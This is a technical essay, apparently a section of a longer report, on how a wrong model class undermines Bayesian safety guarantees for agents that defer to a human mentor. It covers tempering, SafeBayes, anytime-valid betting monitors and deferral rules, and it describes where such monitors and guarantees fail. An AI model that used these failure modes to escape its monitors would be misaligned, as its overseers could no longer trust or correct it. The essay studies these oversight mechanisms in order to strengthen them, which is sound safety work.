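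The most recent evidence points to the approximations that make Bayesian networks practical as a cause of the cold posterior effect. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested seven approximation methods on three image datasets without data augmentation, using up to four types of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The effect depended strongly on the method and little on the type of prior. It was strong for methods that treat each weight as independent of the others and weaker for methods that train several networks and push them apart. Earlier in 2026, Odgers and colleagues had shown that the independence assumption can make predictions too uncertain, which a lower temperature partly corrects.

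This doesn't settle the debate, because Cheng and colleagues tested only simple priors with fixed settings and chose their training settings by accuracy, which may not give the best uncertainty estimates. But none of the explanations supports transferring the safety proofs to neural networks. If the likelihood or the prior is wrong, the network's Bayesian model is misspecified, and if the approximation is at fault, the network doesn't have the posterior that the proofs describe.

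Sharpening can also remove the disagreement that a deferring agent relies on. Suppose a model that predicts a disaster has 1% of the leading model's weight. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the imitator's rule keeps it in the top set. At $T = 0.1$, its relative weight falls to $10^{-20}$ and the rule excludes it, even though the lower temperature may improve the average prediction.

### Accuracy on average and accuracy where it matters

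The evidence supports approximate realizability in the following sense. When a new input $x$ comes from the same distribution $P$ as the training data, the trained network $\nu$ is often close to the true process $\mu$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[D\big(\mu(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\nu(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a classifier, the corresponding measure is the error rate. Test results suggest that $\varepsilon$ is small for many tasks, but the compression bounds don't prove this, because they don't say how well the true process would do.

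A low average error over $P$ gives limited protection once an agent chooses its own actions. Suppose a classifier that labels actions as safe or dangerous is wrong on 0.1% of inputs from $P$. If the agent's choices make some inputs up to 500 times as common as they were in training, the error rate can rise to 50%. If the agent reaches inputs that never occurred in training, the error rate on $P$ does not limit the error rate on those inputs. An agent that searches for high predicted reward may well seek out inputs where the network overestimates reward.

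Errors also add up over time. Under realizability, a Bayesian mixture's total extra log loss never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$. Finzi and colleagues use a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, in which the expected loss is

$$E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

for a model with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens. The other symbols are positive constants, and $E$ represents the randomness of the text itself. If the formula holds, a network of fixed size has an extra loss of at least $A/N^a$ per token however long it trains, so its total extra loss grows without limit. Even if the network were so large that this term vanished, an extra loss that shrank like $1/D^{1/3}$ would grow a hundredfold in total when the data grew a thousandfold. This doesn't prove that the truth is missing from the class, since gradient descent may simply learn more slowly than exact Bayesian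 inference. But over the range where the formula fits, these networks don't behave like a Bayesian mixture with a fixed budget for errors.

The safety half of Ebtekar and Cohen's result doesn't need the true environment to be in the class, but it does need the agent to keep enough weight on hypotheses in which a new event brings a very low reward. The three papers they cite measure how well networks learn or how simple they are, not whether they preserve such hypotheses. If every reward in training was positive, the simplest function that fits the data predicts that rewards will stay positive after the hot valve opens.

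## Tempered posteriors and the SafeBayes method

Enlarging the model class is one response to misspecification. Another is to keep the class and learn from it more slowly. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, before combining it with the prior:

$$w_n(\nu) \propto w(\nu)\prod_{i=1}^n \nu(x_i)^\eta.$$

A learning rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. At a rate of 1/4, evidence that would normally multiply the odds between two models by 16 multiplies them by 2.

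Tempering can exactly correct some kinds of overconfidence and help keep the best approximating model in a cautious agent's top set. But it can't add a hypothesis that the class lacks, and the right learning rate depends on how the models are wrong, which the designer usually doesn't know.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Bayes' rule normally assumes that one of the models generated the data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker argued in 2016 that the rule makes sense without this assumption. As Jewson explains, they treat the posterior as the best balance between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. They choose a measure of closeness under which updating on one batch of data and then another gives the same posterior as updating on both at once.

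If the likelihood is only a measure of fit, other measures can replace it. A Gibbs posterior uses a loss $\ell$ chosen for the task:

$$w_n(\theta) \propto w(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta, x_i)\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ can be something other than a model of the data, such as the temperature at which an alarm should sound, with a loss of 1 for each false or missed alarm. Doubling the loss wouldn't change which temperature is best, but the posterior would narrow as if each observation had been counted twice. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine the learning rate.

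The choice of loss also determines which errors count. Log loss grows without limit as the probability a model assigned to an observation approaches zero, so a single outlier can change which model scores best. Jewson reviews several losses that limit the influence of outliers. These could be harmful in a safety application, since the outlier might be the accident. A designer could instead give extra weight to errors about accidents, but this only helps if the data contain accidents.

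### A case that tempering repairs exactly

Suppose that in every model, a gauge's readings vary around an unknown mean with a variance of 1, but the true variance is 4. The ordinary 95% interval is then too narrow, as in Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, and covers the true mean only about 67% of the time. A learning rate of 1/4 doubles the interval's width and raises its coverage to 95%.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) uses this kind of example as a benchmark because the ideal learning rate is known to be the assumed variance divided by the true variance.

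Jewson points out that a single rate generally can't correct the spread for several parameters at once. Suppose a second gauge has a true variance of 1, as the models assume. At a rate of 1/4, the interval for its mean is twice as wide as necessary and covers the mean 99.99% of the time. A rule by Lyddon, Holmes and Walker would give a compromise rate of 5/8, at which the intervals would cover the first mean about 78% of the time and the second about 99%. Other methods avoid this by adjusting the shape of the log-likelihood separately in each direction.

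### The central condition

Let $\mu$ be the true process and $\nu^*$ the best approximating model. The central condition with rate $\eta$ requires that for every model $\nu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\left(\frac{\nu(x)}{\nu^*(x)}\right)^{\eta}\right] \le 1.$$

The condition limits how often, and by how much, any rival can predict an observation better than $\nu^*$ by luck. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, use it to prove how quickly tempered posteriors learn. With $\eta = 1$, the condition holds if the class contains the truth or is convex. If it holds at one rate, it also holds at every lower rate. For the normal models with variance 1 and normal data with variance 4, Grünwald and Mehta's result implies that it holds exactly when $\eta$ is at most 1/4, the same rate that corrected the interval.

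The condition has a useful consequence for top sets, which follows from a short calculation that isn't taken from Grünwald and Mehta. The inverse of the tempered weight of $\nu^*$ after $n$ observations is

$$\frac{1}{w_n(\nu^*)} = \sum_\nu \frac{w(\nu)}{w(\nu^*)}\prod_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{\nu(x_i)}{\nu^*(x_i)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

If the observations are independent, each new one multiplies every term by a factor that averages at most 1. The sum is therefore a non-negative supermartingale that starts at $1/w(\nu^*)$, and the probability that the weight of $\nu^*$ ever falls to $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w(\nu^*)$. Under the imitator's rule, any model with weight at least $\alpha$ is in the top set, so the best approximating model has the same protection that the true model had in the original proof. If the data depend on what the agent does, the condition must hold after every history, with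 the same $\nu^*$ each time.

The closest published result is in *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* by Dey, Martin and Williams (2024). They replace the sum over models with a single running estimate, refitted before each observation, and take the ratio of its tempered likelihood to that of $\nu^*$. Under the central condition, the probability that this ratio ever reaches $k$ is at most $1/k$. They use this bound to construct a set of plausible parameters that contains the best one with the stated probability, even if someone checks the data continually and stops whenever they like.

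For the driver who overtakes at half of all opportunities, the imitator's models give overtaking probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6, and the central condition holds for rates up to about 0.11. With an ordinary posterior and $\alpha = 0.01$, the imitator drops the better model first in about 37% of runs. At a rate of 0.11, this probability is at most 2%, and a random-walk calculation gives about 1%. However, the imitator then needs about 5,500 answers from the driver before it drops either model, compared with about 170 with the ordinary posterior.

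With two equally weighted models, tempering has the same effect as using an ordinary posterior with a smaller $\alpha$, about $10^{-18}$ in this example. The two methods differ when the prior weights are unequal, because a smaller $\alpha$ also admits models that started with very little weight, whereas tempering leaves the prior unchanged.

Keeping $\nu^*$ in the top set is less valuable than keeping the truth there. The data in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* may contain no direct record of harm. Suppose one theory of a factory predicts every sensor reading better than its rivals but is wrong about what the fumes do to people, which no sensor records. The guardrail's highest estimate of harm is then at least this theory's estimate, but both can be far below the true probability.

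### Two equally wrong coins

In the example of the fair coin and the models that put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4, the central condition fails at every positive rate. Each flip multiplies the tempered likelihood ratio of one model to the other by $1.5^\eta$ or $1.5^{-\eta}$ with equal probability. The average factor,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1.5^{\eta} + 1.5^{-\eta}\right),$$

is above 1 for any $\eta > 0$. At a rate of 0.1 it is only 1.0008, but over 10,000 flips this compounds to about 3,700.

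A fixed low learning rate therefore only delays the false confidence. After 1,000 flips, an ordinary Bayesian is more than 95% sure of one of the two wrong models in 82% of cases. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the same state after 100,000 flips.

To prevent this, the rate has to shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of flips. For 1,000 flips, the rate is about 0.03. This gives the log-odds a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the agent typically ends up with weights between 40% and 60%. The same is true after a million flips at a rate of 0.001.

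Such low learning rates slow learning when the data favor one model over another. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, 1,000 flips would typically give an ordinary Bayesian odds of about $10^{35}$ to 1 in favor of the true model, while the tempered agent would be only about 93% sure. Grünwald and Mehta find a similar slowdown in general. For simple model classes in the worst case, the best learning rate they find is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the extra loss also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. An agent with no planned end date would have to keep lowering its rate, so the supermartingale argument, which needs a fixed rate, wouldn't cover the whole time it runs.

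### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

Grünwald proposed SafeBayes in 2012 as a way to choose the learning rate from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen describe the algorithm as follows:

1. List some candidate rates. In their main experiment, these were 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
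3. Draw a model at random from that posterior, and calculate its expected log loss on the next observation. Add this to a running total.
4. Choose the rate with the lowest total, or the highest such rate if there is a tie.

The total for a given rate is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\nu \sim w_{i-1}}\big[-\ln \nu(x_i)\big].$$

An ordinary Bayesian score averages the models' probabilities and then takes the logarithm, so a posterior can score well because its models' errors cancel out. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, two equally weighted models that put the probability of heads at 0.5 and 0.9 are both wrong, but their average is correct. SafeBayes takes the logarithm of each model's probability before averaging, so this cancellation doesn't improve the posterior's score.

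In 2012, Grünwald proved that when the rate is chosen this way, the average of the successive posteriors eventually concentrates on the best approximating model. The proof assumes that the likelihood ratios between models are bounded and that the prior gives enough weight to models close to the best one. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the averaging is necessary only for the proof.

SafeBayes doesn't reliably fix the problem with the fair coin. The models that put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4 have the same expected loss on every flip, so the expected total loss is the same at every learning rate, and chance determines which rate gets the lowest total. In about half of all long runs, the ordinary posterior gets a lower total than a learner that never updates its prior. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that SafeBayes can detect misspecification here because the posterior keeps returning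 to roughly equal weights on the two models, which a Bayesian wouldn't expect. But the total that the algorithm minimizes doesn't systematically favor a lower rate. This doesn't harm prediction, since neither model is better than the other, but it matters a lot for a deferring agent, because false confidence stops the agent from asking its mentor.

### The regression experiment

Grünwald and van Ommen tested SafeBayes on a standard statistical task, predicting a number $Y$ from up to 50 inputs. Each candidate model uses the first $p$ inputs, with $p$ between 0 and 50, and assumes $Y$ is a weighted sum of them plus normal noise of constant variance. In reality, $Y$ is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise.

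The experiment had two versions. In the first, the noise had a constant variance of 1/40, so the class contained the true distribution. In the second, each data point was either ordinary or "easy", with equal probability. Ordinary points had a noise variance of 1/20, and at easy points all the inputs and $Y$ were exactly zero. The average noise variance was still 1/40, and the class still contained the correct weighted sum, so only the assumption of constant noise was wrong.

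Standard Bayes did very well without the easy points but very badly with them, even though they lie exactly where the true formula predicts. It favored models with far too many inputs, and its squared error was around three times that of the best model until it had seen about 100 data points. It also underestimated its own errors. It recovered later, but the recovery took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. They suspect that with unlimited inputs it would never recover.

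SafeBayes usually chose a rate of about 0.4 at 100 data points and quickly settled on the model with four inputs. It needed about twice as many data points as in the first version to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable because half the points carried almost no information. When the class contained the truth, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes.

A standard Bayesian method, which picks the learning rate under which the data are most probable, did not work because it picked rates too close to 1. Several common model selection methods, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

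Grünwald and van Ommen call their extreme setup "evilly chosen" and say that a statistician who looked at the data would probably have picked a different model. The effect was smaller when the easy points weren't exactly at zero. With one other widely used prior, standard Bayes worked well until they increased the share of easy points. The experiment shows that a wrong noise assumption can ruin an otherwise adequate model, but not how often this happens in practice.

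### Hypercompression

The failure is surprising because a Bayesian mixture's total log loss can never be much higher than that of the best model in the class, even if every model is wrong. In the regression experiment, the mixture had a lower log loss than the best model, a phenomenon Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. If the data had come from a model drawn from the prior, the mixture would beat that model by $K$ nats with probability at most $e^{-K}$. In one run, the mixture's lead after about 90 data points corresponded to a probability below $e^{-30}$.

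The mixture achieved this by predicting an unusually small variance at the easy points, which greatly reduced its log loss there. Its predictions of $Y$ at the other points were inaccurate, which increased its log loss, but by less. Half the points were of each kind, so the mixture had lower log loss overall despite its poor squared error. Standard Bayes is therefore the better choice when only log loss matters.

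A pessimistic agent with a top set evaluates plans under individual models, so good prediction by the mixture is not enough. Under hypercompression, the mixture can predict well while most of its leading models are bad, and the bound on the mixture's log loss does not rule this out. SafeBayes scores the models one at a time, so its criterion is closer to what such an agent needs.

### Other ways to choose the rate

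Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods by checking how often their 95% credible regions, the ranges of parameter values that hold 95% of the posterior, contained the target parameters. The table gives the results under severe misspecification for the normal models with the wrong variance and for a regression in which the size of the noise depended on one of the inputs.

| Method | How it chooses the rate | Normal models | Regression |
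|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Lowest total loss of randomly drawn models | Too low | Too low |
| Holmes and Walker | Matches the information gained to what a correct model would provide | Too low | Too low |
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | Matches the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data | About 95% | Too low |
| Syring and Martin | Resamples the data and adjusts the rate until 95% of the regions contain the original estimate | About 95% | About 95% |

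All four methods did well when the misspecification was mild. Syring and Martin's method has an advantage in this comparison because they designed it to get the coverage right, whereas SafeBayes aims at good prediction. Their method is slow, however, and Wu and Martin note that nobody had formally proved that it works.

All four methods failed in a third test, which estimated how much a medical measurement has to improve before patients feel better. Wu and Martin fitted a logistic model to data that didn't follow one. When the misspecification was severe, the best approximating model gave the wrong threshold, and a lower learning rate only widened the interval around the wrong value. Changing the loss mattered more here than tuning the learning rate. Wu and Martin switched to a Gibbs posterior that scored each threshold directly by how often it misclassified patients. With this loss, Syring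 and Martin's method achieved 95% coverage, while SafeBayes chose learning rates that were too high.

Miller and Dunson's *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) derives tempering differently, from a "coarsened" posterior that conditions on the model having produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data. In its standard form, the coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered posterior with a learning rate of $a/(a+n)$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $a$ reflects how closely the designer expects the models to fit. With $a = 100$, a thousand observations count as about 91, and a million count as just under 100.

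This limits how certain the agent can become. With $a = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the imitator with the models 0.42 and 0.6 would usually keep both in its top set forever, because their divergences differ too little to matter. It would then rarely settle on the worse model, but it would also keep asking the driver at 18% of opportunities. Coarsening therefore gives up one of the main attractions of the original guarantees, that the agent eventually needs little help.

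Researchers are still looking for better rules:

- Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for the rate that, in one important version, is never higher than the rate from a standard matching method. The resulting posteriors are more spread out, and in numerical examples they tended to reduce undercoverage.
- *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) matches the posterior's variance to an estimate based on how the result changes when each observation gets slightly more or less weight.
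- *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats the rate itself as an unknown quantity to infer.
- *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) concerns a method that compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. It identifies an exact degeneracy in Gaussian models, where such a check may be unable to tell one rate from another.

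### What a tempered pessimistic agent would gain

A pessimistic agent with a tempered posterior would usually keep more models in its top set, so it would consider more ways for a plan to go wrong and defer to its mentor more often. If the truth is in the class, the central condition holds at every rate up to 1, so the bound on the probability of losing the true model is no worse than it is without tempering.

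If the model class doesn't contain the true environment, Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem could also hold in a modified form. The best approximating model and a copy of it that switches to zero reward after a dangerous event $E$ make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so tempering doesn't change the ratio of their weights. If the central condition holds after every history before $E$, with the same best model throughout, the probability that the agent is the first to cause $E$ is at most $(1-\beta)/(c\,w)$, where $w$ is now the prior weight of the best model.

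The agent would also learn more slowly. At a learning rate of 1/4, a good model that starts with little weight needs about four times as much evidence to outweigh the other models, so an initial period of watching the mentor would have to be about four times as long. This is a serious drawback with a universal prior, which may give the true model a starting weight of $2^{-1000}$.

The designer still has to choose the learning rate. If it is too high, the protection fails, as Dey and colleagues warn about their own method. They choose the rate by resampling the data, which worked well in their simulations, but their proof doesn't cover it. Resampling also suits independent observations better than the single continuing history of an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. A disaster that has never happened contributes nothing to the score of any learning rate.

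Tempering doesn't restore a model that gave probability zero to something that happened, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. It also doesn't add models to the class. In the example of the machine that wears out after 500 uses, even a learning rate of 0 would leave the guardrail's estimate for use 501 at 2%, because both of its models are already in the top set.

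## Detecting a wrong model class from inside and deferring on that signal

A tempered posterior makes an agent less certain, but it doesn't show whether every model in the class is wrong. To detect that, the agent has to compare its models' predictions with what happened. It can then defer to its mentor when the two don't match. This works for errors that recur in the data, but it can't warn of a harm that has no precedent.

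### Why the posterior can't show it

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that a Bayesian agent only ever gives probability to the hypotheses it started with. Even when none of those hypotheses is true, the agent gives probability one to converging on the truth.

Adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" only adds one more ordinary model, because Bayes' rule requires a probability for each observation under that hypothesis. For coin flips, a natural choice is to give every sequence of a given length the same probability, which is the fair-coin model.

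The spread of the posterior doesn't help either. In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) fitted a standard Bayesian curve-fitting method to points on either side of a gap. Its uncertainty band badly missed the true curve in the gap. After five more data points, the band shrank to almost nothing everywhere, although it had already been far too narrow.

### Predictive checks

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst many times draws a model from the posterior and uses it to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one. The analyst then compares the real data with the simulations, by eye or with a test statistic, a number that summarizes some feature of the data. If almost no simulation looks like the real data, something is wrong with the models, even if nobody has a better one.

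In an example from their own research, Gelman and Shalizi modeled how income affects votes in US elections, assuming the same effect in every state. When they plotted the fitted curves against survey averages, they saw that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut. They learned this from the plots, without computing the probability that any model was true.

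The result depends on the choice of statistic. In the fair-coin example, the agent's two models put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4. After 504 heads in 1,000 flips, the agent gives the 0.6 model 96% of the weight. If the statistic is the number of heads, the real data are hardly alarming. About 4% of simulations have 504 or fewer heads, because the agent draws the 0.4 model about that often. If the statistic is the distance from 500 heads, fewer than one simulation in a billion comes as close as the real data, because both models predict a distance of about 100.

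Statisticians also disagree about whether these checks detect errors often enough. In *Conditioning on posterior samples for flexible frequentist goodness-of-fit testing*, Bhaduri, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) offer a related test that builds comparison datasets from posterior samples, and prove that its false-alarm rate is approximately correct for any test statistic.

A simpler check, which an agent can run as it goes, is to compare its actual log loss with the loss it expected. The 0.6 model implies an average loss of 0.673 per flip. On a fair coin its actual average is 0.714, and after 1,000 flips the total excess is more than six standard deviations. A loss that is too low is also a warning, as in the hypercompression that Grünwald and van Ommen found. But this check can't show that the fair-coin model is wrong, because that model's loss is 0.693 for heads and tails alike, so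 it would pass even if the coin always landed heads.

For models with a continuous parameter, one can also compare the quantities $H$ and $J$ from the sandwich formula, which are equal if the model is correct. White proposed a test of this kind in 1982. For the gauge whose readings have a variance of 4 when every model assumes 1, $H$ is 1 and the estimate of $J$ will be close to 4. If the model were correct, the estimate of $J$ from 50 readings would usually be between 0.6 and 1.4. This test can also miss a wrong model. If the model assumes independent flips of a coin with unknown bias, the estimates of $H$ and $J$ are identical for every sequence, including one that strictly alternates between heads and tails.

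### A test that the agent can check at any time

An agent that monitors itself will check its models repeatedly, which gives an ordinary test many chances to raise a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) ran 10,000 simulations of 200 fair coin flips each. A standard test for bias with a nominal error rate of 5%, applied at five points in each run, raised a false alarm in 16.5% of runs. A betting test raised one in 3.1% of runs.

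Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain how betting tests work. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each observation, at odds that are fair if the model is right. If the model is right, the gambler's wealth is a non-negative supermartingale, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor can therefore check the wealth after every observation and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. If the gambler has a specific rival model in mind, the bets that make money fastest multiply the wealth by the likelihood ratio of the rival to the model.

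The monitor tests a whole class by running a separate game against each model and tracking the lowest wealth across the games, which statisticians call an e-process. If the class contains the true model, the chance that the lowest wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

In the coin example, let the rival be the fair-coin model. In the game against the 0.6 model, a head multiplies the wealth by $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$ and a tail by $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$. In the game against the 0.4 model, the factors are swapped. One head and one tail therefore multiply the wealth by 1.042 in both games, a gain of about 0.02 nats per flip. If heads and tails stay balanced, the wealth in both games reaches 20 after 148 flips. A surplus of either delays the alarm, so it takes about 250 flips on average. Raising the threshold to 1,000, which limits the false-alarm rate to at most 0.1%, increases the average only to about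 490.

The posterior swings between the two models forever, but the evidence against both keeps growing. The test also detects a failure that the posterior doesn't reveal. In an earlier example, a learner became almost certain of a model that put the daily chance of a disaster at one in a billion, when the true chance was one in 10,000. At the first disaster, a rival with the correct probability multiplies its wealth against that model by 100,000. By then, the routine events have usually discredited the other model as well.

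*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that in online monitoring, a badly chosen rival can leave a test powerless even when the model is false. For example, if the coin is fair, a gambler who bets according to a rival that puts the probability of heads at 0.9 loses money against both wrong models. Ramdas and colleagues describe two safer choices. The gambler can spread the money over many rivals in advance, or estimate a rival from the data so far and update it before each bet. Spreading the money evenly over every possible bias raises the average time to the alarm from 250 flips to about 400.

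A very large model class makes detection harder. If the class includes a deterministic model for every possible sequence of flips, one of them will always have predicted the data perfectly, so the lowest wealth can never exceed 1. The monitor could instead bet against the agent's whole mixture, but then the chance of a false alarm when a particular model is true is at most 5% divided by that model's prior weight, which is no guarantee if the weight is small.

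### Why not add the rival to the class?

Every successful bet against a model corresponds to a rival model that predicted better. If the designer can write down a rival good enough to signal that the model class is wrong, it seems the designer should have included it in the class from the start.

Adding the rival to the class is right when the rival predicts everything the agent needs to know. If the designer thinks that the coin may be fair, the fair-coin model belongs in the class. But an agent that plans needs models that predict the consequences of each action it could take, whereas a rival only has to predict some feature of the data better than the existing models do. A rival that captures a rise in a machine's fault rate may not identify the cause or predict which other parts will fail.

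If the rival is an ordinary member of the class, its success shifts the posterior to it, so the agent becomes confident again and stops asking for help. The success of a rival used only as a monitor makes the agent defer instead.

A designer could combine the two by adding the rival to the class with a reward of zero for anything the agent does on its own. A pessimistic agent such as Cohen and Hutter's would then defer whenever the rival was in its top set. But flexible rivals lose weight slowly even when the class contains the truth. Suppose a fair-coin model starts with the same weight as a rival that spreads its weight over every bias. If the coin is fair, the rival's weight typically takes about 1.6 million flips to fall to 0.1%.

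### A deferral rule

In the earlier example, a machine's fault rate jumps from 1% to 50% after 500 uses, while the guardrail's models use fault rates of 1% and 2%. A monitor could bet that the rate will jump to 50% at some unknown use, reserving a share $1/(t(t+1))$ of its money for a jump at use $t$. The share for use 501 is about one in 250,000, but once the part has worn out, it grows so quickly that the alarm comes after about 12 uses, or six faults. A monitor that didn't know the new rate would need one or two more.

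An agent should run separate games for the parts of its experience that matter most, such as fault reports, rewards and the mentor's choices. It can average the wealth of several gamblers, and the guarantee still holds if the designer fixes the weights in advance. A threshold of 20 seems reasonable when a false alarm only takes up the mentor's time. Adding such a monitor to Cohen and Hutter's agent wouldn't weaken its safety theorem, because an agent can't be the first to cause an event while its mentor is acting.

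After an alarm, the mentor should take over every action covered by the failed models. The alarm should stand even if the gambler's wealth later falls by chance, because the agent still needs a new model class. The designers can use predictive checks to find out what was wrong with the old one. They then start a new game with one unit of money while the mentor is still in control. To keep the total false-alarm rate below 5%, they can allow the $k$th class a rate of 5% divided by $k(k+1)$, which is 2.5% for the first class and 0.83% for the second.

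The agent can act again once the new class has gone long enough without an alarm that a serious error would have triggered one, although this never shows that the class contains the truth. Smaller errors take longer to detect. An error of 10 percentage points in the coin's bias will almost certainly trigger the alarm within 1,000 flips, but an error of one point takes about a hundred times as long.

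An imitator learns about the demonstrator only by asking, so its monitor gets no new evidence once the imitator stops asking. In the earlier example of left and right turns, the imitator drops one of its two models after 144 answers on average and then never asks again, usually before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm. If it kept asking at random on 1% of steps, the alarm would come after roughly 125 more answers, or 12,500 steps. A self-monitoring imitator therefore has to keep asking some questions that are unnecessary according to its models.

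### A robot that notices unexplained corrections

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a robot arm carrying a cup can detect that its hypothesis space is wrong. The robot learns people's preferences from how they move or push its arm. It assumes that a person chooses an input with probability proportional to $e^{-bC}$, where $C$ is the cost of the resulting motion and effort under a given hypothesis about the person's preferences. Most such methods fix $b$, but this robot estimates it. A low $b$ means the input looks almost random under that hypothesis. If the most probable $b$ is low for every hypothesis, the robot can stop and ask.

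In one test, 12 people guided the arm. The robot's hypotheses covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right hypothesis for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which none of the hypotheses covered, the robot's confidence was low for all of them. But when the participants themselves started from a different position, some of their demonstrations avoided both their bodies and the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop.

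In a second study, another 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. The robot estimated $b$ from how efficiently the push produced the change in the features it knew about. For instance, a sideways push that happens to lower the cup slightly is probably not meant to correct its distance from the table. The less likely a known feature was to explain the push, the less the robot learned from it. When the corrections concerned a feature the robot lacked, its behavior was significantly closer to the desired behavior than if it had learned from every push ($p = 0.001$). When it had the right feature, there was no significant difference. The participants also reported less unintended learning.

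The robot still didn't learn what people wanted. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't tell a missing preference from a wrong model of how people make mistakes, and that in a richer class some hypothesis may explain almost any single input. Learning less from an unexplained correction is a poor rule for safety, because the robot's models may be unable to explain an order to shut down. It is better for the robot to stop and ask, as Bobu and colleagues suggest for collaborative tasks.

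### Predicting one's own errors

Lahlou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's errors. A model's expected error on an input is the sum of the error from randomness that no model could predict and the excess due to the model itself. For example, if the outcome has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a forecast $f$ has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + (f-m)^2$. The second model learns to predict the total from data that the first hasn't trained on. Subtracting an estimate of $\sigma^2$, perhaps from repeated measurements, leaves the excess. The excess includes errors due to misspecification, which disagreement among the models in a posterior can miss.

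Lahlou and colleagues tested their error predictor on a network that classifies photographs of animals and vehicles, using pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. To train the predictor, they left some categories out of the classifiers' training and then used those categories as examples of unfamiliar inputs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error on the house numbers was 0.426, compared with 0.381 for an ensemble of networks that measures uncertainty by disagreement. The two methods did equally well at separating familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Lahlou and colleagues note that a system could send difficult inputs to a human.

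A correlation of 0.426 is too low for a deferral rule to depend on. The error predictor is also a learned model, and its training data contain only errors that someone has observed. It can generalize to similar errors, but nothing guarantees that it will recognize errors of a different kind.

### Checking a simulator against the real world

Scientists face a similar problem in simulation-based inference, where they run a simulator with many parameter settings and train a neural network to infer the parameters from the output. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) warns that such networks can give overconfident or biased answers when real data don't look like the simulations. Cosmologists may have only one real sample to check, much like an agent with one continuing history. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025)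 proposes two diagnostics for the single-sample case and notes that realistic simulators are always wrong to some degree.

*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends estimating how probable the real data are under the simulator. If they are far less probable than all the simulated datasets, the simulator is probably wrong. Researchers can run this check before training the inference network. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) describes training a classifier to tell real data from simulated data. If the classifier does this easily, the simulator fails to reproduce some feature of the real data.

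Some papers also address what to do after a failed check. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) combines a misspecification test with valid inference about the parameters that bring the simulator closest to the truth. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* gives the user a predictively oriented posterior as an immediate replacement. Switching to that posterior may be the wrong response for a deferring agent, since a better-fitting forecast can still omit the danger.

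### What no test can detect

Suppose environments A and B give the same probabilities to everything the agent observes up to step $t$, and differ only afterward. Any test is a function of those observations, so

$$P_B(\text{alarm by step } t) = P_A(\text{alarm by step } t).$$

If the agent's class contains A and the test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the test has at most a 5% chance of warning in B before the difference appears. For example, A could be a chemical plant where opening the hot valve is harmless, and B one where opening it destroys the plant. No test can tell them apart while the valve stays closed, and an alarm after it opens comes too late to save the plant in B.

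Tests and pessimism about anything new complement each other. Tests catch errors that build up gradually or happen repeatedly, and pessimism prevents unprecedented harm. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent would not be the first to open the hot valve, even if its class omitted the true environment. A monitor would catch the worn-out machine after about six faults, although neither of the guardrail's models allows for wear.

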